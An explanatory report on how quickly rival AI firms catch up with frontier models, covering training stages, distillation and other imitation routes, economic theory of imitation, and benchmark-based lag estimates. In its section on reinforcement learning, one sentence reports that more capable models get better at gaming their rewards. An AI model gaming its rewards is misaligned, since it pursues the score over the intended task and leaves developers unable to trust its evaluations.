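# How fast rivals catch up with frontier AI models: imitation, distillation and the spread of know-how among firms

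## What it means to catch up with a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at its date, and a firm that releases one seldom holds the lead alone for long. On September 1, 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the highest-scoring model that the public could then use. By September 9, its rival OpenAI had matched it with GPT-6 Astra. According to *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the two models scored equally on both of the firm's main indices, and Astra did so at a lower cost. The Chinese company Moonshot AI took longer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) counted 64 days between the release of Fable 5.1 and that of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with a matching score that anyone could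 download.

The leader is the firm that first reaches a given capability, and a follower is one that reaches it later. The lag is the time between the first model to reach a given score and the follower's first model to reach it. Because it is measured between releases, the lag can be shorter than the time a rival needs to copy. OpenAI's eight days, for example, were far too few for copying. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a rough figure of three months for a new training run, so OpenAI must have been building Astra well before it could study Fable 5.1. Moonshot's 64 days are also too few to train a model from scratch, but they may be enough for the shorter stages at the end of training.

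### How a firm builds a model, and what outsiders can see

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion of them. Training sets these values in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the firm gathers a huge body of text, code and other data and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. This takes compute, the processing power that firms use to train, test and run models. Most of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments, as Epoch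 AI notes, because a firm has to find out which designs are worth training at full size.

Outsiders see very little of this stage if the model is closed, meaning that customers can use it only through its maker's service. Firms usually keep the data mix, the network design and the failed experiments to themselves. Even the amount of compute is a guess. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations as six times the number of parameters used for each token times the number of training tokens, but makers of closed models seldom publish either number. Epoch AI's table lists an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. It lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's closed GPT-5, about eleven times as much, and marks that figure as speculative. It has no figure for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5.

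A pretrained model continues a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning makes it better at both by training it further on example answers, some written by people and many generated by other models. Developers keep these examples secret, but the finished model's answers resemble them, and any customer can collect those answers. This makes distillation possible, in which one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher).

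In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and a program or a second model scores each attempt. Training then makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming well because a computer can check the result. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from this stage, but so do some of the problems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more capable models also get better at gaming their rewards. Models trained this way write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. Outsiders see the answer and, depending on the maker, all, some or none of the trace. They do not see the tasks or the scoring rules, and a collection of good tasks with reliable scoring is expensive to build.

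The last step is release, where firms differ most. Many sell access through an API, the paid interface through which programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. A rival can buy access and test the model as much as it can afford, but it can't look inside. Other firms release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Moonshot chose both for Kimi K3.1 Pro, opening the API on October 23 and promising the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The lag behind Fable 5.1 is therefore 52 days if measured to the API opening, or 64 if measured to the promised date for the weights.

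An open release can reveal a lot. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the company published a technical report with Kimi K3, along with fast code for the network's attention calculations, a library for communication between chips, and tools for running AI agents at scale. But weights don't record how a model was trained. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro. Anyone with the weights can test how well the model hacks, but outsiders can learn only from Moonshot what data it removed and how much.

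### The routes by which a capability reaches a rival

A follower can reach the leader's level by four routes. Each route narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, a test taken from Epoch AI's essay. If both gain equally, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute remains at the same disadvantage. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined.

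Rival laboratories can catch up by working independently with similar inputs. They read the same literature, train on much of the same public text and recruit from the same universities, so they can reach the same result at nearly the same time without learning anything from each other. This probably explains much of the tie between Fable 5.1 and Astra. Independent work is also the only way for a follower to overtake the leader, since the other ways of catching up can at best match it. A shortage of compute can even encourage innovation. The Chinese firm DeepSeek, which was short of compute, invented ways to run a model's attention calculations and do reinforcement learning with less of it. Epoch AI nonetheless expects firms with more compute to innovate faster, because they can run more experiments and pay more for researchers.

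Papers, technical reports and released code save a follower from having to find new methods itself and run all the experiments that failed along the way. But even a firm that understood a new method perfectly on the day of release would still need to do its own training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. The largest laboratories also read what smaller ones publish, so publication helps leaders too.

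**People and know-how.** Much of what a research team knows is tacit knowledge, which its members haven't written down or couldn't. It spreads when researchers change employers or, more informally, through conversation. Rivals also benefit from learning that something can be done at all, which takes much less effort to obtain. Epoch AI compares this demonstration effect to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory's breakthrough, others see that the goal is achievable and devote a lot of effort to it.

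A follower can send a large number of requests to the leader's model and train its own model on the outputs. Epoch AI judges this the most promising route for a firm short of compute and guesses, with little confidence, that it reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold without eliminating it. The follower probably still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works reliably across many kinds of task. This is also the only route a leader can block on its own, by withholding its best model from customers.

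A fifth route is to steal the weights, which gives a rival the finished model without any training. That is a computer security problem and a separate subject.

In practice a follower can use all four at once. For example, a firm might hire two engineers from the leader, read the leader's papers and buy a few million answers. Most disputes about how followers catch up arise because no one can tell from the resulting model's benchmark score how much each contributed.

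### Three meanings of "caught up"

In the simplest sense, a rival catches up when its model scores as high as the frontier model. When Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53, and only Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. By this standard, Moonshot had passed the model that led in early September. But the previous Kimi, K3, had scored 57 in July, two points more than its improved successor, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in between. Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

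Models with the same overall score can also differ in particular skills. Fable 5.1 and Astra tied overall, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 33.2% for Astra and 26.2% for Fable 5.1 on a test of questions about long professional documents.

The second meaning of catching up is being equally useful at work. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) found Kimi K3 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On GDPval-AA, a set of tasks resembling professional work, K3 beat both of them but trailed Claude Fable 5 by 1668 points to 1760. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and under the usual formula a 92-point gap means the stronger model wins about 63% of direct comparisons. That is a real difference, though a customer might accept it for a lower price. Even a test like this leaves out the unclear instructions and long chains of dependent steps in real work. Axios' *China's open-weight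 Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) likewise cautioned on the day of K3's launch that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations may overstate how reliably a model performs in practice. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months on its combined index for early 2026, but six to seven months in cybersecurity.

The third meaning, equal ability to produce the next advance, concerns the firm more than the model. A company can train a student model that scores nearly as well as its teacher, even if it could not have built the teacher. To go further, it needs researchers who know why the method works, its own tasks for reinforcement learning, and enough compute for experiments that mostly fail. Benchmarks don't measure these resources. The gap may also widen because a leader can use its best models in its own research.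 In April, Epoch AI called the gains from this "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years.

A firm can achieve one of the three without the others. A follower may match all of the leader's scores and still depend on the leader for each new idea. A laboratory with excellent researchers may rank below the top because it has too few chips.

### Leaders and followers in late 2026

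On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led all public models in Raschka's comparison, with 368 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. OpenAI is close behind. Its GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Intelligence Index when it came out in November, according to Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 in October, and Google has since released more versions of Gemini 4. Meta is in the next group. Its Muse Spark 1.3 was five points below the two leaders in September, according to Artificial Analysis.

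Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models with 337 points on the Progress Index. The strongest American one is Amazon's Ergo, with 323, a level Claude Fable 5 reached almost six months before Amazon released Ergo's weights. The other prominent makers of open-weight models, Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek, are Chinese. The categories "open-weight", "Chinese" and "follower" overlap heavily at the moment, but not completely. Alibaba sells Qwen3.7-Max only through an API, and OpenAI published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, in 2025.

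All these rankings cover only public models. More than two dozen people told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. One of these models, a research version of Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

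This complicates any measured lag. If a leader finishes a model in March and releases it in September, and a follower releases a model that matches it in November, the public lag is two months. The actual lag is eight months, minus the time the follower's model waited for release. Raschka gives the same caveat about the 64 days. A shrinking public lag can therefore mean that followers have become faster or that the leader is taking longer to release its models.

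### Kinds of evidence

What anyone knows about catching up comes from sources of very unequal quality.

| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Economic theory and surveys of firms | Most of it predates modern AI and concerns other industries. |
| Benchmarks | Questions leak into training data, and firms can tune a model to well-known tests. |
| Held-out tests, whose questions are not public | They are few and often small, and outsiders cannot check the questions. |
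| Case histories | Several causes act at once, and the leader's private dates are mostly unknown. |
| Public reproductions | Teams pick results that look reproducible and often match only a narrow part of them. |
| Controlled experiments | Researchers usually work with models far smaller than the frontier. |
| Companies' logs of suspicious use | The accuser holds the logs, chooses what to publish and has an interest in the outcome. |
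| Legal documents | They record what a party forbids or alleges, which may differ from what happened. |
| Market data | Prices and market shares also reflect brand, distribution and available compute. |

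## What economics says about imitation and its costs

Economists studied imitation long before there were AI firms, because it affects whether research is profitable. A firm that spends heavily on a discovery will find it hard to earn the money back if rivals can use the discovery for less. Appropriability is the extent to which an innovator can keep the gains from its innovation. A spillover is a benefit that other firms get from one firm's research without paying for it.

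### Why knowledge is hard to sell and hard to keep

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treats invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Information can cost a great deal to produce and very little to pass on, so the first buyer can reproduce it and become a competing seller. Buyers also can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. The owner could use the information instead of selling it, but Arrow thought that any productive use would reveal at least part of it, and that employees who changed firms would spread more.

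He doubted that patents could solve this. Suppose elaborate tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might make users of that metal pay. But a second inventor who hears of the result and starts testing chemically related metals has also used the discovery, and a patent law would have to be impossibly subtle to charge for that use. This is an early description of the demonstration effect.

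Arrow argued that once knowledge exists, society gains most if everyone can have it for the cost of passing it on, but that at that price no firm has a commercial reason to produce it. He therefore expected competitive markets to spend too little on research. Half a century later, in *The Economics of Inventive Activity over Fifty Years*, Arrow (2012) described temporary monopoly as the generally accepted main source of innovators' profits. His impression was that licensing brought in little and that patents mattered only for a limited range of products, such as drugs.

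A company that is first to sell an invention can still lose the market. The British company EMI introduced its CAT scanner, a machine that produces cross-sectional images of the body, in the United States in 1973. It lost the market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. The economist David Teece used the case in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper, to examine who profits from an invention. He argues that this depends partly on how easily others can copy it. Coca-Cola can sell its drink while keeping the syrup formula secret, but the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints, is almost impossible to protect.

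Teece argued that where copying is easy, profits tend to go to whoever controls the complementary assets, such as manufacturing, marketing and service capabilities, that turn an invention into a business. IBM's 1981 personal computer contained nothing very advanced, yet IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. Assets specialized to the innovation matter most, since a firm can usually rent or buy general-purpose equipment.

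Imitation can speed up innovation. *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) models industries in which each advance builds on the last, as spreadsheet programs did from VisiCalc through Lotus 1-2-3 to Microsoft's Excel. In the model, adding a second firm that tries a different approach raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but less than doubles it. An imitator takes some of the inventor's current profit but makes the next advance more likely, and the inventor can profit from that advance too.

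A simplified example with invented numbers, leaving out research costs, shows when an inventor gains from being imitated. Suppose an inventor working alone has a 50% chance of making each further advance, and progress stops at the first failure. Counting the original invention, the inventor can expect two advances and keeps their full value. Now suppose a rival takes half the value of every advance but also does research. If the two firms' approaches are different enough to raise the chance of success to 80%, they can expect five advances. The inventor's half is worth 2.5 advances, which is more than it would get alone. If the approaches overlap and the chance rises only to 70%, they can expect 3.3 advances. The inventor's half is then worth about 1.7 advances, so imitation leaves it worse off.

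Bessen and Maskin's result requires that imitation take time or money, because the inventor's revenue would fall to zero if rivals could enter immediately and at no cost. As evidence for their result, they cite American software, where court decisions in the 1980s and 1990s greatly strengthened patents. The firms that acquired most of the new patents then reduced their research spending relative to sales. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one industry in a period when much else was changing.

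### What imitation cost in other industries

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of imitation costs in 1981. As Mansfield recounts in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated how much imitation would cost and how long it would take. Imitation cost included everything from applied research to building a plant and starting to market the product. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale, which can be much longer than the lag between the two products' releases.

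On average, imitation cost 65% as much as innovation and took 70% as long. The cost ratio varied widely, and for about half the products it was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how from related products that no patent disclosed and rivals could not easily get.

Patents gave less protection against imitation than one might expect. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitating their products by a median of 11%, or about 30% for prescription drugs and 7% for electronics and machinery. Mansfield (1984) reported in *R&D and Innovation* that, outside the drug industry, a lack of patent protection would have affected less than a quarter of the patented innovations. He also found that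 a few large firms tended to hold less of the market in industries where imitation was cheap and easy.

Two larger surveys asked research managers how firms protect their innovations. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports answers from 650 managers in 130 lines of business, who rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories, which gave the share of their innovations that each method had protected effectively. The table gives the average answers for new products.

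| Method of protection | Levin and colleagues (scale of 1 to 7) | Cohen and colleagues (share of innovations) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 53% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 43% |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.1 | not asked |
| Manufacturing capabilities | not asked | 46% |
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.3 | 35% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 51% |

Lead time is near the top in both surveys. Secrecy rose from last place to a near tie for first, and Cohen and colleagues could not say why. The two surveys used different scales and samples, but the rise remained when Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 matching industries. Secrecy ranked first or second in none of these industries in the earlier survey and in 24 of them in the later one. Both surveys record managers' opinions, and a method that protects only a tenth of a firm's innovations may protect most of their total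 value.

Levin and colleagues also asked managers how firms learn about a rival's new product. Managers rated independent research highest, at 5.0, so firms learned a lot about each other's products by doing similar work themselves. Reverse engineering (examining a product to work out how it functions) scored 4.8 and licensing 4.6, while hiring the rival's researchers and reading publications each scored 4.1. Duplicating a major unpatented product typically took one to three years and cost 51 to 75% of the innovator's research budget, close to Mansfield's average. Managers most often said that only three to five firms could do it.

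The survey showed almost no relationship between how slow copying is and how well lead time works. Levin and colleagues suggest that lead time and learning can protect profits even when duplication is fairly quick and cheap.

Society gains more from innovation than innovators do, partly because of spillovers. Mansfield and co-workers estimated that 17 industrial innovations had a median annual return of 25% to the innovating firm and 56% to society. The difference includes lower prices for customers as well as benefits to other firms, so it does not measure what rivals gained.

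### A simple formula for the return to being first

A firm choosing between leading and following can compare what the lead earns with what it costs:

**Return to being first = (extra monthly margin × months of lead) − extra research cost**

The extra monthly margin is the additional profit, before research costs, that the leader earns each month because no rival has an equal product. The extra research cost is what the leader spends on development beyond what a follower would have to spend.

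Suppose, for illustration, that the leader spends $1 billion on development and earns an extra $100 million for each month of its lead. If a follower pays 65% as much, in line with Mansfield's average, being first costs $350 million more than following. If imitation costs only 40% as much, the difference is $600 million.

| Lead | Extra margin | Return if imitation costs 65% | Return if imitation costs 40% |
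|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $300 million | −$50 million | −$300 million |
| 6 months | $600 million | +$250 million | $0 |
| 12 months | $1,200 million | +$850 million | +$600 million |

The leader breaks even after three and a half months in the first case and six months in the second. Cheaper imitation therefore hurts the leader even if followers take just as long to catch up, and it may also shorten the lead.

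The formula leaves out several factors. Leading is more attractive than it implies because some customers stay after the lead ends, and because a leader can use its new model in its own research before anyone else has an equal one. But the extra margin probably shrinks as rivals get close. Market data on AI firms can test whether early customers stay.

### How well the theory fits AI

Patents probably protect AI firms poorly. In Levin and colleagues' survey, computer makers rated the protection from product patents 3.4 out of 7, while drug makers rated it 6.5. Much of an AI firm's valuable knowledge is also about training processes, and Cohen and colleagues found that patents protect processes less well than products because infringement is harder to detect. A firm that patented a reinforcement learning method would have to publish it and then show that a rival was using it inside its own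 data center.

Secrecy protects a process better than a product. Teece describes petrochemical firms that license a refining process and supply its catalyst, which licensees can analyze without learning how to make more. Open weights resemble that catalyst, since they don't show how their maker trained the model. The comparison doesn't hold for distillation, because a firm can collect a large set of training examples by running a rival's model for a month, whereas even a year of running a catalyst doesn't produce a new one. Arrow's point that use reveals information applies especially strongly to AI models, because customers can use the answers they pay for to train a competitor.

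Experiments are the main expense that copying might save. Suppose, again with invented shares, that they take up 70% of a leader's compute bill and the final training run takes the rest. A follower that skipped all the experiments would pay 30% of the leader's bill, and one that skipped half would pay 65%. The evidence suggests that followers have to run more than a small fraction of them. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

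Compute can't be shared the way ideas can, because a chip busy with one firm's training run isn't available to another. This makes compute the most important complementary asset in AI, needed for experiments, training and serving customers. In Teece's terms it is mostly a generic asset, the kind he expected any firm to be able to obtain. But firms can't always obtain it when chips are scarce or when, as now, American export controls limit what Chinese firms can buy. Teece worried about innovators that lacked complementary assets. AI leaders usually have more compute than the firms that copy them, so easy copying threatens them less than his theory of loosely protected inventions would suggest.

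Managers in the 1980s rated lead time highly at a time when duplicating a major product usually took a year or more. They probably would not have rated the 64-day lead that Claude Fable 5.1 had over Kimi K3.1 Pro as highly. Levin and colleagues also surveyed only manufacturing firms with publicly traded securities, and acknowledged that small start-ups were underrepresented.

### Whether copying can close a tenfold compute gap

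In the Epoch AI essay on how firms with less compute keep up, Anson Ho judges copying by whether it helps the follower more than the leader. One way to measure this is to multiply each firm's compute by its efficiency, the capability it gets from each unit of compute. If only the follower becomes four times as efficient, a tenfold gap in the result shrinks to two and a half times.

Ho doubts that copying research ideas helps followers much more than it helps leaders. Knowledge and people move in both directions. Some researchers leave OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French firm, while others leave universities, which have little compute, for the largest laboratories. Some inventions even favor the leader. The efficiency gain from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, grows with training compute. Ho also cites an estimate from research on spillovers that a firm's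 market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. He admits that market value isn't directly comparable with compute, so the figure only suggests that ordinary spillovers are too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

There are reasons to expect more from copying. A follower has smaller training runs, so it loses less when a risky design fails and can try designs that a leader would avoid. Ho accepts this, but notes that many of the most important innovations, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute. Reasoning models are also the best example of a breakthrough that followers reproduced with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as many for its earlier o1. If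 that is about right, DeepSeek matched o1 on at least some benchmarks with a tenth of the training compute. Ho treats such cases as rare, though he doesn't rule out more of them.

Distillation is a stronger counter-argument because it mostly helps followers, who have a better model to learn from. Even so, Ho doesn't expect it to close a tenfold gap.

A follower can also stay close behind without closing the gap. Suppose that compute multiplied by efficiency grows tenfold a year at every firm. A follower at a tenth of the leader's level is then always twelve months behind. If distillation reduces that disadvantage to a factor of two and a half, the lag falls to about five months and stays there as long as both firms keep growing at that pace. This would explain how the gap in resources can remain large while the lag is only a few months. It fits Ho's tentative view that Chinese firms have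 kept a fairly steady distance from the frontier because the compute gap hasn't changed much.

In April 2026, Ho concluded that firms with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 that autumn, which is harder to reconcile with his conclusion. But Moonshot matched only a public model, and the leaders had stronger unreleased models.

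## How far behind followers are on combined benchmarks

Ho's argument that followers can stay a few months behind with a tenth of the compute depends on measuring that gap. No single benchmark can measure it for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right, and laboratories report results on different tests. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one score and count the months between a leader first reaching a given score and a follower matching it. Most compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, which covers most Chinese followers but leaves out closed followers such as Meta.

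### How many benchmarks become one score

The most detailed of these scores is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. In the simplest version, each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

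**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

This S-shaped curve is called the logistic function. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three.

In the ECI, AI models take the place of students, and whole benchmarks replace questions. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. Each benchmark also has a slope, which multiplies the difference between a model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. When the slope is steep, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a small range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes this statistical model as about the simplest that could work.

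The method can compare two models that share no test. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one, while a third model scores 95% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If the benchmarks have equal slopes, the third model's results place the hard benchmark three units above the easy one. Model A's score places it two units above the easy benchmark. Model B's score places it level with the hard benchmark, which is three units above the easy one, so B is more capable despite its lower percentage.

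The units are arbitrary, since adding ten to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In June 2026 the index covered 168 models and more than 50 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, which runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from developers and benchmark creators.

### From a score to a number of months

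Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, has an ECI of 151.6 in the table that Epoch AI published that May. OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5 Pro (150.2), both from 2025, scored slightly lower. The first closed model in the table to reach Kimi K2.6's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, with 153.45. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

That figure is uncertain because the table gives K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the bottom of the range, the lag is more than eight months, since GPT-5 had already passed that score in August 2025. No closed model had reached the top of the range by April 20, so a true score there would mean no lag. By September, Epoch AI had more data and had narrowed the range to between 149.4 and 152.6, which gives a lag of five to eight months.

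This calculation treats the closed models' scores as exact, which they aren't. Errors also tend to shift several models' scores together, because a misjudged benchmark affects every model tested on it. To account for this, Epoch AI repeatedly draws benchmark scores at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and refits the whole index each time. An open-weight model counts as level with a leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits.

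This rule favors the follower. It gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, but the average rises to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the leader's. The average gap was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take almost seven months, which is closer to six months than to four.

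K2.6 also never matched Gemini 3 Pro, which scored almost two points higher. K2.6's five-month lag is backward-looking, meaning that it measures the time since the frontier passed the follower's score. A forward-looking lag is the time from a leading model's release until a follower matches its score. The table below shows forward-looking lags, calculated from scores and release dates in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

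| Closed model | Release | First open-weight model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 25, 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 27, 2026 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 16, 2026 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 16, 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | Kimi K3, July 16, 2026 | 5.3 |
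| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | None by September 1, 2026 | More than 5.9 |

The two methods can produce very different estimates. DeepSeek's R1 came out 34 days after OpenAI's o1, the first closed model to score higher than R1, so R1's backward-looking lag is about one month. But R1 scored three points below o1, and no open-weight model matched o1 until more than seven months after o1's release.

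A backward-looking lag measures how long ago a leader first reached the best follower's current level of capability. A forward-looking lag measures how long it takes for any follower to match a leader's model, which is closer to the months of lead in the formula for the return to being first. Nearly all published estimates are backward-looking and therefore give the shorter figure.

### Why published estimates differ

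Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by three months on average since January 2023. In February 2026, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, put the gap at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine (*Open models in perpetual catch-up*). The GitHub user yaroslavvb calculated lags from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran on models going back to the early days of ChatGPT.

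| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Lambert | February 2026 | Overall judgment | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | SemiAnalysis tests, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
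| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, six months behind in SemiAnalysis's tests and 6.9 months behind on Epoch AI's September table. The estimates differ even more for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It has the smallest lag in yaroslavvb's data, at 2.2 months, but GPT-5, the first closed model to reach its ECI score, did so 8.5 months earlier.

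yaroslavvb scored every model, old and new, on the same recent version of the Artificial Analysis index, which includes difficult new tests such as long tasks in a computer terminal. Developers probably put less effort into such tasks when they trained GPT-5 than they do now. If so, older closed models score low on this index, and the first closed model to match a new follower will be a recent one. The ECI includes more benchmarks from earlier periods, so it gives older closed models more credit for what they could do.

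The average lag also depends on which days are counted. yaroslavvb measures lags only on days when an open-weight model beats all earlier ones, which is when followers look best. Epoch AI averages over every day, including the months when the best open-weight model is getting older. K2.6 was 153 days behind when it came out and 191 days behind by May 28, because no better open-weight model had replaced it. On July 15, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model on the September table, with a lag of almost eight months, but Kimi K3 came out the next day and reduced the lag to 4.4 months.

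Epoch AI's own figures also aren't fully comparable with each other, because old scores change when it adds benchmarks and refits the index. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was almost six points below GPT-5. In the September 2026 table it is three points below, though neither model had changed.

Lambert objects to combined scores because they can hide one very poor result among several good ones, and because laboratories can tune their models to well-known public tests. His objection carries some weight because he is a prominent advocate of open models, yet thinks the index makes them look closer to the frontier than they are. He expects them to stay close only in programming, because public code is plentiful and computers can check the results.

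Epoch AI's results for individual skills suggest that a single average hides a lot. In its furniture test, models answer questions on 60 photos taken during the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. Few laboratories are likely to train for such an unusual skill, so the result may be a better guide to general ability than a famous benchmark, though it is only one small test.

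### Lags among the closed firms

Firms with closed models also follow one another. One way to measure this is to find each firm's first model above a given score. The table below lists these models for an ECI of 153, using both the May and the September data.

| Firm | First model above 153, May data | First model above 153, September data | Days after Google, May and September |
|---|---|---|---|
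| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | Same | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | Same | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | Same | 79 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, February 17, 2026 | Grok 4.5, July 8, 2026 | 91 and 232 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 8, 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 9, 2026 | 141 and 233 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were less than three months behind Google in both tables. The dates for xAI and Meta are much less certain. When Epoch AI refitted the index, Meta's Muse Spark fell from 155.1 to 152.6, and Meta's lag grew by three months. In the September data, the Chinese company Alibaba passed 153 before xAI and Meta did, with its closed model Qwen3.7-Max. Moonshot passed it a week after Meta. The top three American firms therefore lead xAI and Meta by about as much as they lead the best Chinese firms.

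The order in which firms reach a score also depends on the score. OpenAI was the first to pass 158, in March 2026, and Anthropic followed 96 days later with Claude Fable 5. Google had no model at that level in the September data.

GPT-4 had the highest ECI for 352 days, but the leading models since then have stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. That figure overstates how quickly firms overtake each other, because a firm often overtakes its own model. On the September table, OpenAI led from September 2024 until Claude Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, except for two periods when Google led for 16 and 23 days. OpenAI's three stretches in the lead lasted between 180 and 216 days. But rivals were often close behind, and some of the differences were smaller than the margin of error.

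OpenAI then briefly became the follower. In July 2026, a month after Fable 5's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Fable 5, at less than half the cost per task. This result and the eight days between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that the best-funded firms are usually weeks or a few months apart.

### Unreleased models, release dates and faster progress

All these figures compare public models, so they leave out the delay between the end of each model's training and its release. Cloutier and colleagues give two examples of this delay for leading models. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026, as they assume, the delay before Claude Fable 5's release was 114 days.

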